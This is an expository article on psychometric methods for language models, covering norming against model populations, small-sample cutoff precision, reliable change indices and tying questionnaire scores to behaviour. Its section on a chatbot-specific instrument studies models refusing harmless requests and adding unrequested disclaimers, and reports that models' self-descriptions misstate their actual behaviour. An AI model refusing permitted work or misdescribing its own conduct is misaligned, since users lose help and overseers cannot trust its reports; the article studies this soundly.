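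A T-score of 50 in this system is therefore the average for a set of characters, most of whom have an added trait, rather than for models in their ordinary state. Without added traits, the 25 models in the published table average about 47 for anxiety and 46 for depression. The standard deviation also reflects differences between characters, which are larger than differences between models. Gemma-2 9B has an anxiety T-score of 61 on the published norms, but 74 when measured against the 25 models' averages, which have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

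Vasiliuk and colleagues used the T-scores to describe each model's starting profile. They were mainly interested in how far adding a trait to a character moved a model's scores, so they compared each model's scores for the same character with and without the trait. In the larger models trained to follow instructions, a strong trait moved the score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. This mainly shows that models follow a character description, though Vasiliuk and colleagues treat it as evidence that the MMPI is valid for models. Ye and colleagues distinguish measuring a model's default tendencies from measuring the range of characters it can play, and these norms suit the second purpose.

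Vasiliuk and colleagues say their adaptation "is not intended to diagnose", but they keep some of the interpretation used for human scores. They label scores above 70 as high and write that extreme scores "usually indicate pathological traits", though nothing in their calculation supports this.

Norming does not remove response style either. The researchers excluded Falcon-7B Instruct as invalid because it answered "true" 96% of the time, but their results table still includes its scores, which are above 55 on 13 of the 15 content scales. A reader who saw only the T-scores would conclude that the model had almost every kind of problem.

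### Placing models on human scales

Shao and colleagues did the opposite and compared nine models with people. From a public dataset of about a million responses to a 50-item personality questionnaire, they kept 603,322 with valid answers to every item and only one submission from the same internet address. For each of five traits they calculated:

z = (model's average score − human mean) / human standard deviation

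The z-score is a T-score without the rescaling, so a z of 1 corresponds to a T of 60. The researchers also marked the range containing the middle 95% of people. On most traits, the models scored higher than the average person and varied less than people do, with the largest differences in conscientiousness and emotional stability.

Shao and colleagues present this as a description and do not assume that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both groups. Even as a description, the emotional stability result has a weakness, because the models left 27% of those items unanswered and the researchers averaged the rest. The people had answered every item, so the two scores may be based on different questions.

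A more ambitious proposal comes from Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They want to express AI results on scales tied to the whole world's population, and they reject a population of models as a reference point because AI progress makes it "very volatile". Their scales cover 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and an item's difficulty depends on the share of people who would get it right:

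difficulty = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer has a difficulty of 2. Since no test has sampled the whole world, the researchers ask language models to estimate the global success rate from a smaller group's results and a description of that group.

They tested this method on cases with known answers by having language models predict a full sample's results from one subgroup's. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for assuming that the full sample matched the subgroup. On an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, but the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated more strongly, at 0.83.

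Even if the estimates improve, the approach does not extend to symptoms. A correct answer to a mathematics question is correct for both a person and a model, so both can be scored on the same scale. A questionnaire item such as "trouble relaxing" has no correct answer and therefore no success rate. For clinical questionnaires, researchers have to compare a model either with a stable human reference group that may not be comparable or with other models, which are comparable but keep changing.

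### How precise a norm from 20 models can be

The MMPI's conventional cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, a T-score of 65. A small reference group gives only rough estimates of the mean and the standard deviation, and both errors affect the cutoff. If the scores follow a bell curve and the models are an independent random sample, the cutoff's standard error is approximately:

SE = SD × √(1/n + 1.5² / (2(n − 1)))

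The first term under the root comes from the mean and the second from the standard deviation. With 20 models, the terms are 0.050 and 0.059, which gives a standard error of 0.33 standard deviations, or 3.3 T-points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.5 T-points, in each direction.

| Reference group | Size | 95% interval around a cutoff of T = 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested by Shao and colleagues | 9 | ± 9.8 |
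| The 20-model example | 20 | ± 6.5 |
| Models tested by Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 | ± 4.1 |
| German sample for the GAD-7 | 2,519 | ± 0.6 |
| People in the personality dataset | 603,322 | under ± 0.1 |

With a sample of 20 models, a cutoff meant to mark the top 7% could mark anything from the top 20% to the top 2%. A new model with a T-score of 68 would be above the estimated cutoff, but nobody could be confident that it was above the true one. The thresholds in Cacioli's validity scales also come from 20 models and have the same limitation. Human norms are far more precise, but that does not make people a suitable comparison group for language models.

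The uncertainty in this calculation applies when someone uses the cutoff to say that a score is unusual for language models in general. If the reference group is only "these 20 models", its mean and standard deviation are exact, because there is no wider population to estimate. The T-score then describes a position on a closed list, and "third highest of 21" gives much the same information more plainly.

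Models are also not independent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* notes that its 25 models therefore amount to a smaller effective sample. Statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. If the 20 models consist of five families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and they estimate the mean only as precisely as eight independent models would. The estimate of the standard deviation loses somewhat less precision, and the interval around the cutoff widens from 6.5 to about 9 T-points on either side.

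Nobody has measured ρ for symptom questionnaires, but studies of other tasks suggest it could be high. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software and found that their answers carried as much information as 1.6 independent answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about two independent judges. Using models from many developers helps less than one might expect, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

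These studies measured agreement on individual questions, most of which had right answers, so their figures do not apply directly to questionnaire totals. Results for personality and symptom scores are mixed. In the MMPI study, models from the same family tended to have similar profiles. Shao and colleagues found that two Claude models had nearly identical scores, while two Gemini models had very different ones.

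### Which models belong in the group

The choice of models can matter as much as their number. Plisiecki and colleagues scored 50 models on the main dimension of their answers. The scores have a mean of zero and, judging from the share of variance the dimension explains, a standard deviation of about 4.6. On the T-score scale, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 62 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 34. A small group with one model from each company would have a quite different average depending on which Gemini model the researcher picked.

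Mixing models at different stages of training causes a similar problem. The MMPI norms included both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions that developers had then trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Anxiety T-score, base / instruction-trained | Depression T-score, base / instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 61 / 45 | 63 / 45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53 / 44 | 58 / 44 |
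| Llama-3.1 70B | 48 / 43 | 51 / 42 |
| Falcon 7B | 49 / 57 | 48 / 59 |

Falcon's scores probably rose because it tends to answer "true". Instruction training lowered the other three models' scores by 5 to 18 points. Most people use only instruction-trained models, so including base models in the norms would make an ordinary chatbot look unusually calm.

The choice of norm group should depend on the question. A company choosing a chatbot needs a comparison with the other chatbots it could choose. A researcher studying how training changes self-descriptions might also want to include base models. In either case, giving each model family equal weight stops a developer with ten versions from dominating the average, and checking response style first keeps out models whose answers don't depend on the items. A published norm should also report how many models declined the questionnaire, because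 the norm does not describe them.

Even with a well-chosen reference group, a model's high anxiety score may reflect the dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across questionnaires, rather than anxiety. Norming each questionnaire separately doesn't solve this problem. A researcher could check for it by giving the model and the reference group a few unrelated questionnaires and seeing whether only the model's anxiety score is unusual.

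### When a norm stops applying

A norm describes models at one time, and developers replace models quickly. Suppose next year's models deny symptoms more often, so that the GAD-7 average of the 20-model group falls from 4 to 2 and the standard deviation from 3 to 2. A model that still scores 7 would move from a T-score of 60 to 75 with the same answers. Human norms age too, but human populations change much more slowly. Publishing raw scores with the T-scores lets others recalculate the T-scores later. Retesting some old models alongside the new ones would help separate a real shift from a change in procedure. Retesting is easiest with open models because anyone can keep a copy.

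Models available only through a company's servers can also change between tests. Shao and colleagues gave models their questionnaires with one prompt in April 2026 and with a slightly reworded prompt in June. Some models' answers shifted noticeably, while those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little. Because the tests were two months apart, the researchers could not tell how much of the shift came from the new wording and how much from changes to the deployed models.

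A norm also depends on the prompt used to collect it. A session scoring 13 on the GAD-7 would have a T-score of about 50 against Khadangi and colleagues' warm sessions, but an extremely high one against their neutral sessions. A separate norm for each prompt frame would solve this only if researchers could agree on the frames, and Ye and colleagues report no consensus even on temperature or the instructions placed before a test.

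Rewording a test's questions can change how models rank as well as their average score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* asked models about the same traits directly and through scenarios, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. A model near the top of the norms built from one format could therefore fall anywhere in the norms built from the other.

### Comparing a model with itself

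Using a model's own earlier scores as the baseline avoids having to choose a reference group. Clinical psychologists do this when they want to know whether a patient has improved. As *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a distress questionnaire for people recovering from a stroke, explains, a change is reliable if it exceeds what measurement error alone would be expected to produce. The usual formula, by Jacobson and Truax, appears in the documentation for *suddengains*, a software package for finding abrupt improvements during therapy:

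reliable change index = (new score − old score) / S_diff

S_diff = √(2 × SE²)

SE = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation in a comparison group, and r is the questionnaire's test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores when the same people take it twice. SE is the typical error in one score. S_diff is larger because both scores contain error. If nothing has really changed, the index falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so psychologists treat a value outside that range as a reliable change. If SD is 4 and r is 0.85, SE is 1.55 and S_diff is 2.19, so a patient's score has to change by more than 4.3 points to count as a reliable change.

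With a model, researchers can measure the error directly by repeating the test in new sessions. The procedure would be:

1. Run the questionnaire many times under a neutral prompt, and calculate the average and standard deviation of the totals.
2. Do the same in the new condition, such as after an update or under a different frame.
3. Divide each standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs to get the error in each average.
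4. Combine the two errors as S_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and divide the difference between the averages by the result.

Suppose a model averages 3 on the GAD-7 before an update and 5 after it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs both times. With one run before and one after, S_diff is 2.1 and the index is 0.9, so the change could easily be noise. With 20 runs each time, S_diff falls to 0.47 and the index rises to 4.2. With 1,000 runs each time, even a difference of 0.13 points would count as reliable. Researchers should therefore test whether a change is reliable and also decide in advance how large a change would matter.

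Repeating one prompt also captures only part of the error. If every baseline run lists "not at all" first and every new run lists it last, the index may reflect only the reversal. Using the same set of item orders and formats in both conditions avoids this. A baseline of zero is also a problem, because a model that answers "not at all" to every item in every neutral run has a measured error of zero, which makes any increase look infinitely reliable.

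*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the method to accuracy on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model answered every question ten times. The newer versions scored 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points higher overall, but accuracy rose on many questions and fell on many others. Excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, 34% reliably improved and 28% reliably deteriorated for Llama, compared with 47% and 39% for Qwen. For Llama, single runs at a temperature of zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable.

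These percentages are probably too high. Cacioli used one error figure for all the questions in each comparison, although answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. For Llama, a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly stayed at 50%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least that much about half the time. But many of the changes were much larger, so the changes in opposite directions are unlikely to be all noise.

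Researchers using clinical questionnaires should therefore measure the error separately for each model and condition, and look at the item scores as well as the total. A model's GAD-7 total could stay at 7 after an update even if it reports more worry and less irritability.

In the four-frame experiment, the warm and boundary-setting averages were 4.7 standard deviations apart, with about 25 sessions in each frame, which gives an index of about 16. That result pools five product versions, but the change is far beyond measurement error. The index does not show why the answers changed.

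A developer who tests an unchanged model every week for a year should expect two or three false alarms, where a score counts as a reliable change by chance. Real changes can be sudden. Cacioli cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. After a large change, the developer has to decide whether to keep the old baseline, which preserves the history, or set a new one, which makes later changes easier to spot.

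### Relative scores and absolute problems

A norm from models can support statements such as "this model reports more worry than most current chatbots" or "its reports of worry rose after the last update". These statements don't treat the model as a patient, and a developer can follow them up by looking for the cause in the training data or the instructions.

As with people, some models will score above a cutoff of T = 65 even if none of them has anything resembling a disorder. If all developers adopted a training method that made their models describe themselves as desperate, the average raw score would rise, and a typical model would still have a T-score of 50. Comparing the same model's raw scores from before and after the change would reveal the shift, if someone had kept the earlier scores.

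Neither method shows whether a high score is bad. A model with a T-score of 70 for anxiety might check its work more carefully than other models, upset vulnerable users, or behave exactly like a model with a T-score of 50. To find out, researchers have to measure how the models behave outside the questionnaire.

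## Tying scores to behaviour

A questionnaire score that predicted a model's behaviour would be useful even to someone who thinks models have no inner life. A developer could ask a few quick questions to learn which sessions or models to examine more closely. Behavioural anchoring gives a score meaning by measuring how it relates to what the model does in other tasks. The behaviour takes the place of the diagnostic interview, so researchers can again calculate sensitivity and specificity.

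### Setting a threshold from behaviour

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name a behaviour that matters, and define it clearly enough for strangers to recognise it. For an anxiety questionnaire, it might be warning users about unlikely dangers they did not ask about.
2. Collect the model's answers to ordinary requests that give it a chance to do this without asking for it. Keep the questionnaire out of these conversations, because its questions could influence the answers. If the earlier conversation matters, copy it, then continue one copy with the questionnaire and the other with the requests.
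3. Have several people rate each answer without seeing the questionnaire scores.
4. Check whether the ratings are reliable enough to detect a relation.
5. Compare the scores with the ratings.
6. If they are related, choose a cutoff on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.

The cutoff is chosen last because it is useless if the score is unrelated to the behaviour. Testing it on data that weren't used to choose it avoids the inflated accuracy that Levis and colleagues found for the PHQ-9. The resulting cutoff would be for predicting needless warnings rather than diagnosing anxiety.

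Suppose researchers try such a cutoff on 200 new sessions. Raters find the behaviour in 40 sessions, and 50 sessions score above the cutoff. 15 sessions are in both groups.

| Questionnaire score | Shows the behaviour | Does not show it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Below the cutoff | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| All | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The cutoff flags 15 of the 40 sessions that show the behaviour (37.5% sensitivity) and correctly leaves 125 of the other 160 unflagged (78% specificity). Of the 50 flagged sessions, 15 (30%) show the behaviour. At the base rate of 20%, 50 sessions chosen at random would include about 10.

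That gain may be useful if reading sessions takes a lot of work, but it does not justify describing a flagged session as one that shows the behaviour, since 70% of them do not. The gain is also uncertain. With only 50 flagged sessions, the long-run share showing the behaviour could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, a range that includes the base rate. If the same cutoff were used where only 5% of sessions show the behaviour, about 8% of flagged sessions would show it.

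### A questionnaire written for models

The most thorough test of whether models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras. Researchers using human personality questionnaires had already found a gap between the two. This could mean that models' self-reports are uninformative, or that human traits are the wrong terms for describing models. To rule out the second explanation, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

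In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. From the 240 items that used an agree–disagree scale, factor analysis produced five scales containing 100 items:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with them.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
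- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The questionnaire passed the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 on every scale, and models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores from the last 15.

To measure behaviour, Contreras used 20 casual requests, four for each scale, that invited the behaviour without requiring it. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model could answer with strong opinions or a neutral list. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on all five qualities. Contreras also used three models as AI judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge scored every answer that did not come from its own developer's models.

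The table shows the correlations across the 25 models. The third column gives the highest possible correlation with human ratings, given the noise in the measurements.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Highest possible | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
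| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. On guardedness, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report score was far below the average for the models, but its human rating was slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score was a little below average, and its human rating was far above average.

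Verbosity is a partial exception. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 is not clearly different from zero, but when Contreras analysed each request separately, the relationship was positive for 13 of the 20 requests and reliably above zero on average. But models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer answers (the correlation with word count was only 0.12). The scale may instead measure how much unrequested material people notice in an answer.

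### The limit set by noisy ratings

A low correlation between scores and ratings can mean that the two are unrelated, or that the ratings are too noisy to show a relation. Measuring the reliability of both helps to tell these apart:

highest observable correlation = √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the ratings)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half at random and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. After a correction for using only half the ratings at a time, reliability ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness. For the scores, reliability was the correlation between the two sets of runs.

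For guardedness, the limit is √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78. If models' self-descriptions had matched their true guardedness perfectly, the correlation with the ratings would have been about 0.78, and it was −0.14. Dividing the observed correlation by the limit estimates what it would be without noise, which is −0.18 for guardedness. For verbosity the same calculation gives 0.40/0.56, or 0.71. Noisy ratings may therefore explain much of the shortfall for verbosity, but they cannot explain the other four results. (The division magnifies sampling error too, so 0.71 is a very rough figure.)

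The alpha values above 0.93 do not affect this conclusion, because models that consistently misdescribed themselves could produce them too.

The choice of requests is a more serious limitation. When Contreras used only the four requests designed to bring out caution, the correlation for guardedness rose to 0.35, while the correlation for responsiveness fell from 0.18 to −0.42. Each model had only six to nine human ratings on these subsets, so neither figure is dependable. Self-reported caution might still predict behaviour in situations that call for caution, but the evidence against a general relation is much stronger.

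### Why agreement with AI judges can mislead

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often ask language models to judge other models' answers. For responsiveness, relying on AI judges would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the scale works. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings.

The AI judges' responsiveness ratings correlated at 0.59 with people's, so the judges were not simply wrong. Their ratings most likely reflected both qualities that people also noticed and something that also shapes how models describe themselves. Contreras suggests that training gives models a shared standard of how a helpful assistant should sound. A model whose answers fit that standard would get high ratings from other models and might also describe itself as responsive, whether or not people found it so.

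Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the overlap between self-reports and AI ratings. More AI judges might not expose the problem either, since they could all share the same standard. But the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just statistically significant and appeared on one of five scales, so the explanation is still tentative.

The AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in an answer, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were largely measuring length rather than verbosity. A researcher who wants to use AI judges for a behavioural threshold should first compare their ratings with people's ratings of the same behaviour.

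### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models three established human tests of attitudes and compared each test with a task that users might set.

| Test | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far the choice of words followed gender stereotypes |
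| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to a Black or a white person | How much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to the white person were |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | How often the advice supported values such as fairness or loyalty |

They first tested whether the answers were stable. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 144 people. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. On average, the 17 models kept only 65% of their answers on the sexism test, 62% on the racism test and 58% on the morality test. Qwen 2.5 7B kept just 19% on the sexism test. A model could also be stable on one test but not on another. Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers on the sexism test but 48% on the morality test.

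The models' test scores correlated with one another much as people's do. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. A researcher who looked only at these correlations might have concluded that the tests worked.

The comparison with behaviour covered 16 models, after excluding one that could not follow the task instructions. For sexism and racism, the correlations between test scores and behaviour were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. For the moral values, the correlations were weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness, which research on hiring links to worse outcomes for women. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism and to show a bigger racial gap in the neighbourhoods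 they recommended.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item, such as a statement that women are too easily offended, triggers safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. The same could happen on a clinical questionnaire. Training a model to deny having feelings would lower its scores on direct questions about worry, but might not change how it responds to ordinary requests.

The negative correlations need some caution. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the weaker results are compatible with no relation. The researchers checked the reliability of the tests but not of the tasks, so the highest correlation they could have found is unknown. The letter task is also flawed because its list of words about warmth and relationships includes "her" and "him", and "her" corresponds to both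 "him" and "his". Letters about women would therefore contain more of the listed words than otherwise identical letters about men. This would raise every model's sexism score in the task, but it would change the ranking only if some models used more pronouns than others.

### Reported and recommended impulsiveness

Part of the gap might come from pairing a general test with a task that only loosely matches it. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced this problem by building the tasks from the questionnaire items. They turned each item into a statement about the advice a model tends to give, then into realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and the final set contained 2,262 on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness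 and impulsiveness.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. The researchers left out dilemmas on which at least 70% of people agreed, because a model that usually advises caution might still have good reason to recommend quick action in a clear case. They also told the models to commit to one action, which may have made the advice sound more decisive than in normal use.

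*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Models often reported more emotion-driven impulsiveness than they showed in concrete scenarios, with an average gap of 47.5 percentage points between self-report and behaviour. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they measured different kinds of impulsiveness. Together, though, they rule out a simple correction such as assuming models always understate their faults.

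Behaviour also depended on the task. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, the same model's results typically differed by 23.4 points depending on whether it was deciding in the first person, advising someone or carrying out a task. A threshold based on the advice models give might therefore fail for a model working as an agent.

### Symptom scores that changed along with behaviour

The studies above concern traits, attitudes and styles of answering. Results for symptom questionnaires may differ, and the little evidence available is more favourable to them.

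In the oldest of these studies, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tested the six models that had passed their reliability checks. They inserted a short text before each item of a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. Some texts described something that made the writer anxious, and others stated a neutral fact, such as who invented the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher for anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

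The researchers then placed the same kinds of text before questions from a test of social bias. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The story does not contain the answer, so choosing either person counts as biased. Across the models, texts that produced higher anxiety scores also tended to produce more biased answers.

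This is evidence that a symptom score can track behaviour, but two details weaken it. Neutral texts increased biased answers about as much as anxious ones did, compared with no text, so adding any text accounted for much of the increase. And the relation between anxiety scores and bias held in only four of the six models. The exceptions were GPT-4, whose training data had accidentally included the bias test, and Claude-1, for which Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected the same.

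All of these models are long out of date. A more recent experiment, *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players must learn which decks of cards lose money over time. Inducing emotions did not significantly change the models' long-run performance. But anger made them less sensitive to losses, and in some settings it made them explore less and settle on a strategy sooner. Emotional text can evidently change some behaviours without changing others, so a threshold set for one behaviour cannot be used for another.

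Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, changed the behaviour first and then measured the scores. They fine-tuned (further trained) two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each condition used 1,000 everyday situations, such as an invitation to a party, with four numbered responses each. One version of each model learned to choose withdrawn or self-blaming responses, another suspicious ones, and a third healthy ones. The models produced only the number of the response, so they were not trained to write about sadness or fear.

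Milano and Marocco then gave the models the Beck Depression Inventory and a paranoia scale. They did not collect written answers, but calculated how much probability each model gave to the answers that indicate a disorder. These are the averages for Qwen, including two control versions:

| What the model learned to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 13% | 15% |
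| Depressive responses | 88% | 26% |
| Suspicious responses | 23% | 92% |
| Random responses | 32% | 36% |
| Negative responses of any kind | 82% | 66% |

The scores followed the training selectively: the depressive version scored low on paranoia, and the suspicious version scored low on depression. Because the researchers knew what they had trained each version to do, this is the closest anyone has come to having an independent criterion for a clinical questionnaire in models.

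In the last row, a model that had learned to prefer anything negative scored 82% on the depression questionnaire, too close to the depressive version's 88% to tell them apart. A high score on that questionnaire could therefore reveal a general negative bias, but could not show that the bias resembled depression. The paranoia questionnaire was much better at separating the suspicious version from the generally negative one.

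The questionnaires also resembled the training, since both required a choice between numbered options. The training did affect more than these choices, since the healthy version's most likely word to complete "I feel" was "grateful" and the depressive version's was "tired". But Milano and Marocco compared versions at opposite extremes, and almost any test looks accurate when separating extreme cases. A developer would need a threshold that works on ordinary models, whose differences are smaller and have many causes. The researchers also restricted the calculation to the valid answers, so the models could not refuse to answer, as a model in normal use might.

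### Changes within a model and differences between models

These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations across models. A score can rise whenever researchers push a model towards some behaviour and still be useless for ranking different models. Suppose three models complete a questionnaire and a set of tasks before and after the same change in their prompts:

| Model | Score before / after | Sessions showing the behaviour before / after |
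|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 6 | 30% / 50% |
| B | 5 / 9 | 15% / 35% |
| C | 9 / 13 | 5% / 25% |

Within each model, a four-point rise in score accompanies a 20-percentage-point rise in how often the behaviour occurs. But the model with the highest score shows the behaviour least. A cutoff of 10 would flag only model C, and only after the change, even though model C then still shows the behaviour less often than model A did before the change.

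This pattern appears if each model has its own usual level of reporting, which depends on its training and response style. Comparing a model with itself cancels that level out, but comparing it with other models does not. Work by Meyer and colleagues suggests that response style can account for most of the differences between models' scores. Deliberate changes to a model are also often large, which makes their effects easier to distinguish from noise. Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 depressive choices, for example, probably changes its gloominess by more than the difference between two ordinary chatbots.

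Even within one model, a score and a behaviour may be correlated only because the same text influences both. In the experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, the inserted text came before both the questionnaire and the bias test. The same problem would arise with the therapy frames that raised GAD-7 scores by 13 points. If those frames also made a model give more needless warnings, scores and warnings would be correlated across all sessions, but a developer who already knew the frame might learn nothing more from the score. To find out, the developer would need to check whether the score predicts the behaviour among sessions with the same frame.

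Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how much the link between scores and behaviour depends on measuring both in the same conversation. They gave 11 models four tasks, along with questions about the specific behaviour each task measured. For each model, they varied the temperature, the random seed and the instructions to get about 54 pairs of scores and behaviours per task. They compared sessions in which the questions came just before the task with sessions that kept the two apart.

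| Behaviour | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as for people. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relation mostly held for honesty but disappeared for going along with others. The models' self-reports on going along with others stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed, which suggests that answering the questions had influenced what the models did next. In the last row, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias, whether or not the conversations were separate.

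Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall relation between scores and behaviour across separate conversations. A threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for another even when both answer the same questions about the same behaviour.

The kind of question mattered too. A standard personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that broad traits also predict particular actions only weakly in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. The GAD-7 is closer to a broad questionnaire, since its questions are about worry in general rather than what the respondent will do in a given task. Questions about needless warnings would have a better chance of predicting them.

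### When a behavioural threshold would save work

Nobody appears to have published a behavioural threshold for models on the GAD-7 or the PHQ-9. Building one would take hundreds of rated answers, and a developer who has those ratings can use them directly instead of a threshold. Contreras recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on rated samples of its behaviour, and Jung and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real tasks.

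The questionnaire saves work only if its relation to the behaviour carries over to cases that nobody has rated. Researchers should therefore hold out data that matches the intended use. To monitor one model, they can choose the cutoff on some of its sessions and test it on others, then repeat the test after each major update. To screen new models, they have to hold out whole models, preferably all those from one developer, because related models may share reporting patterns. A cutoff that works across one model's sessions could still misclassify a new model.
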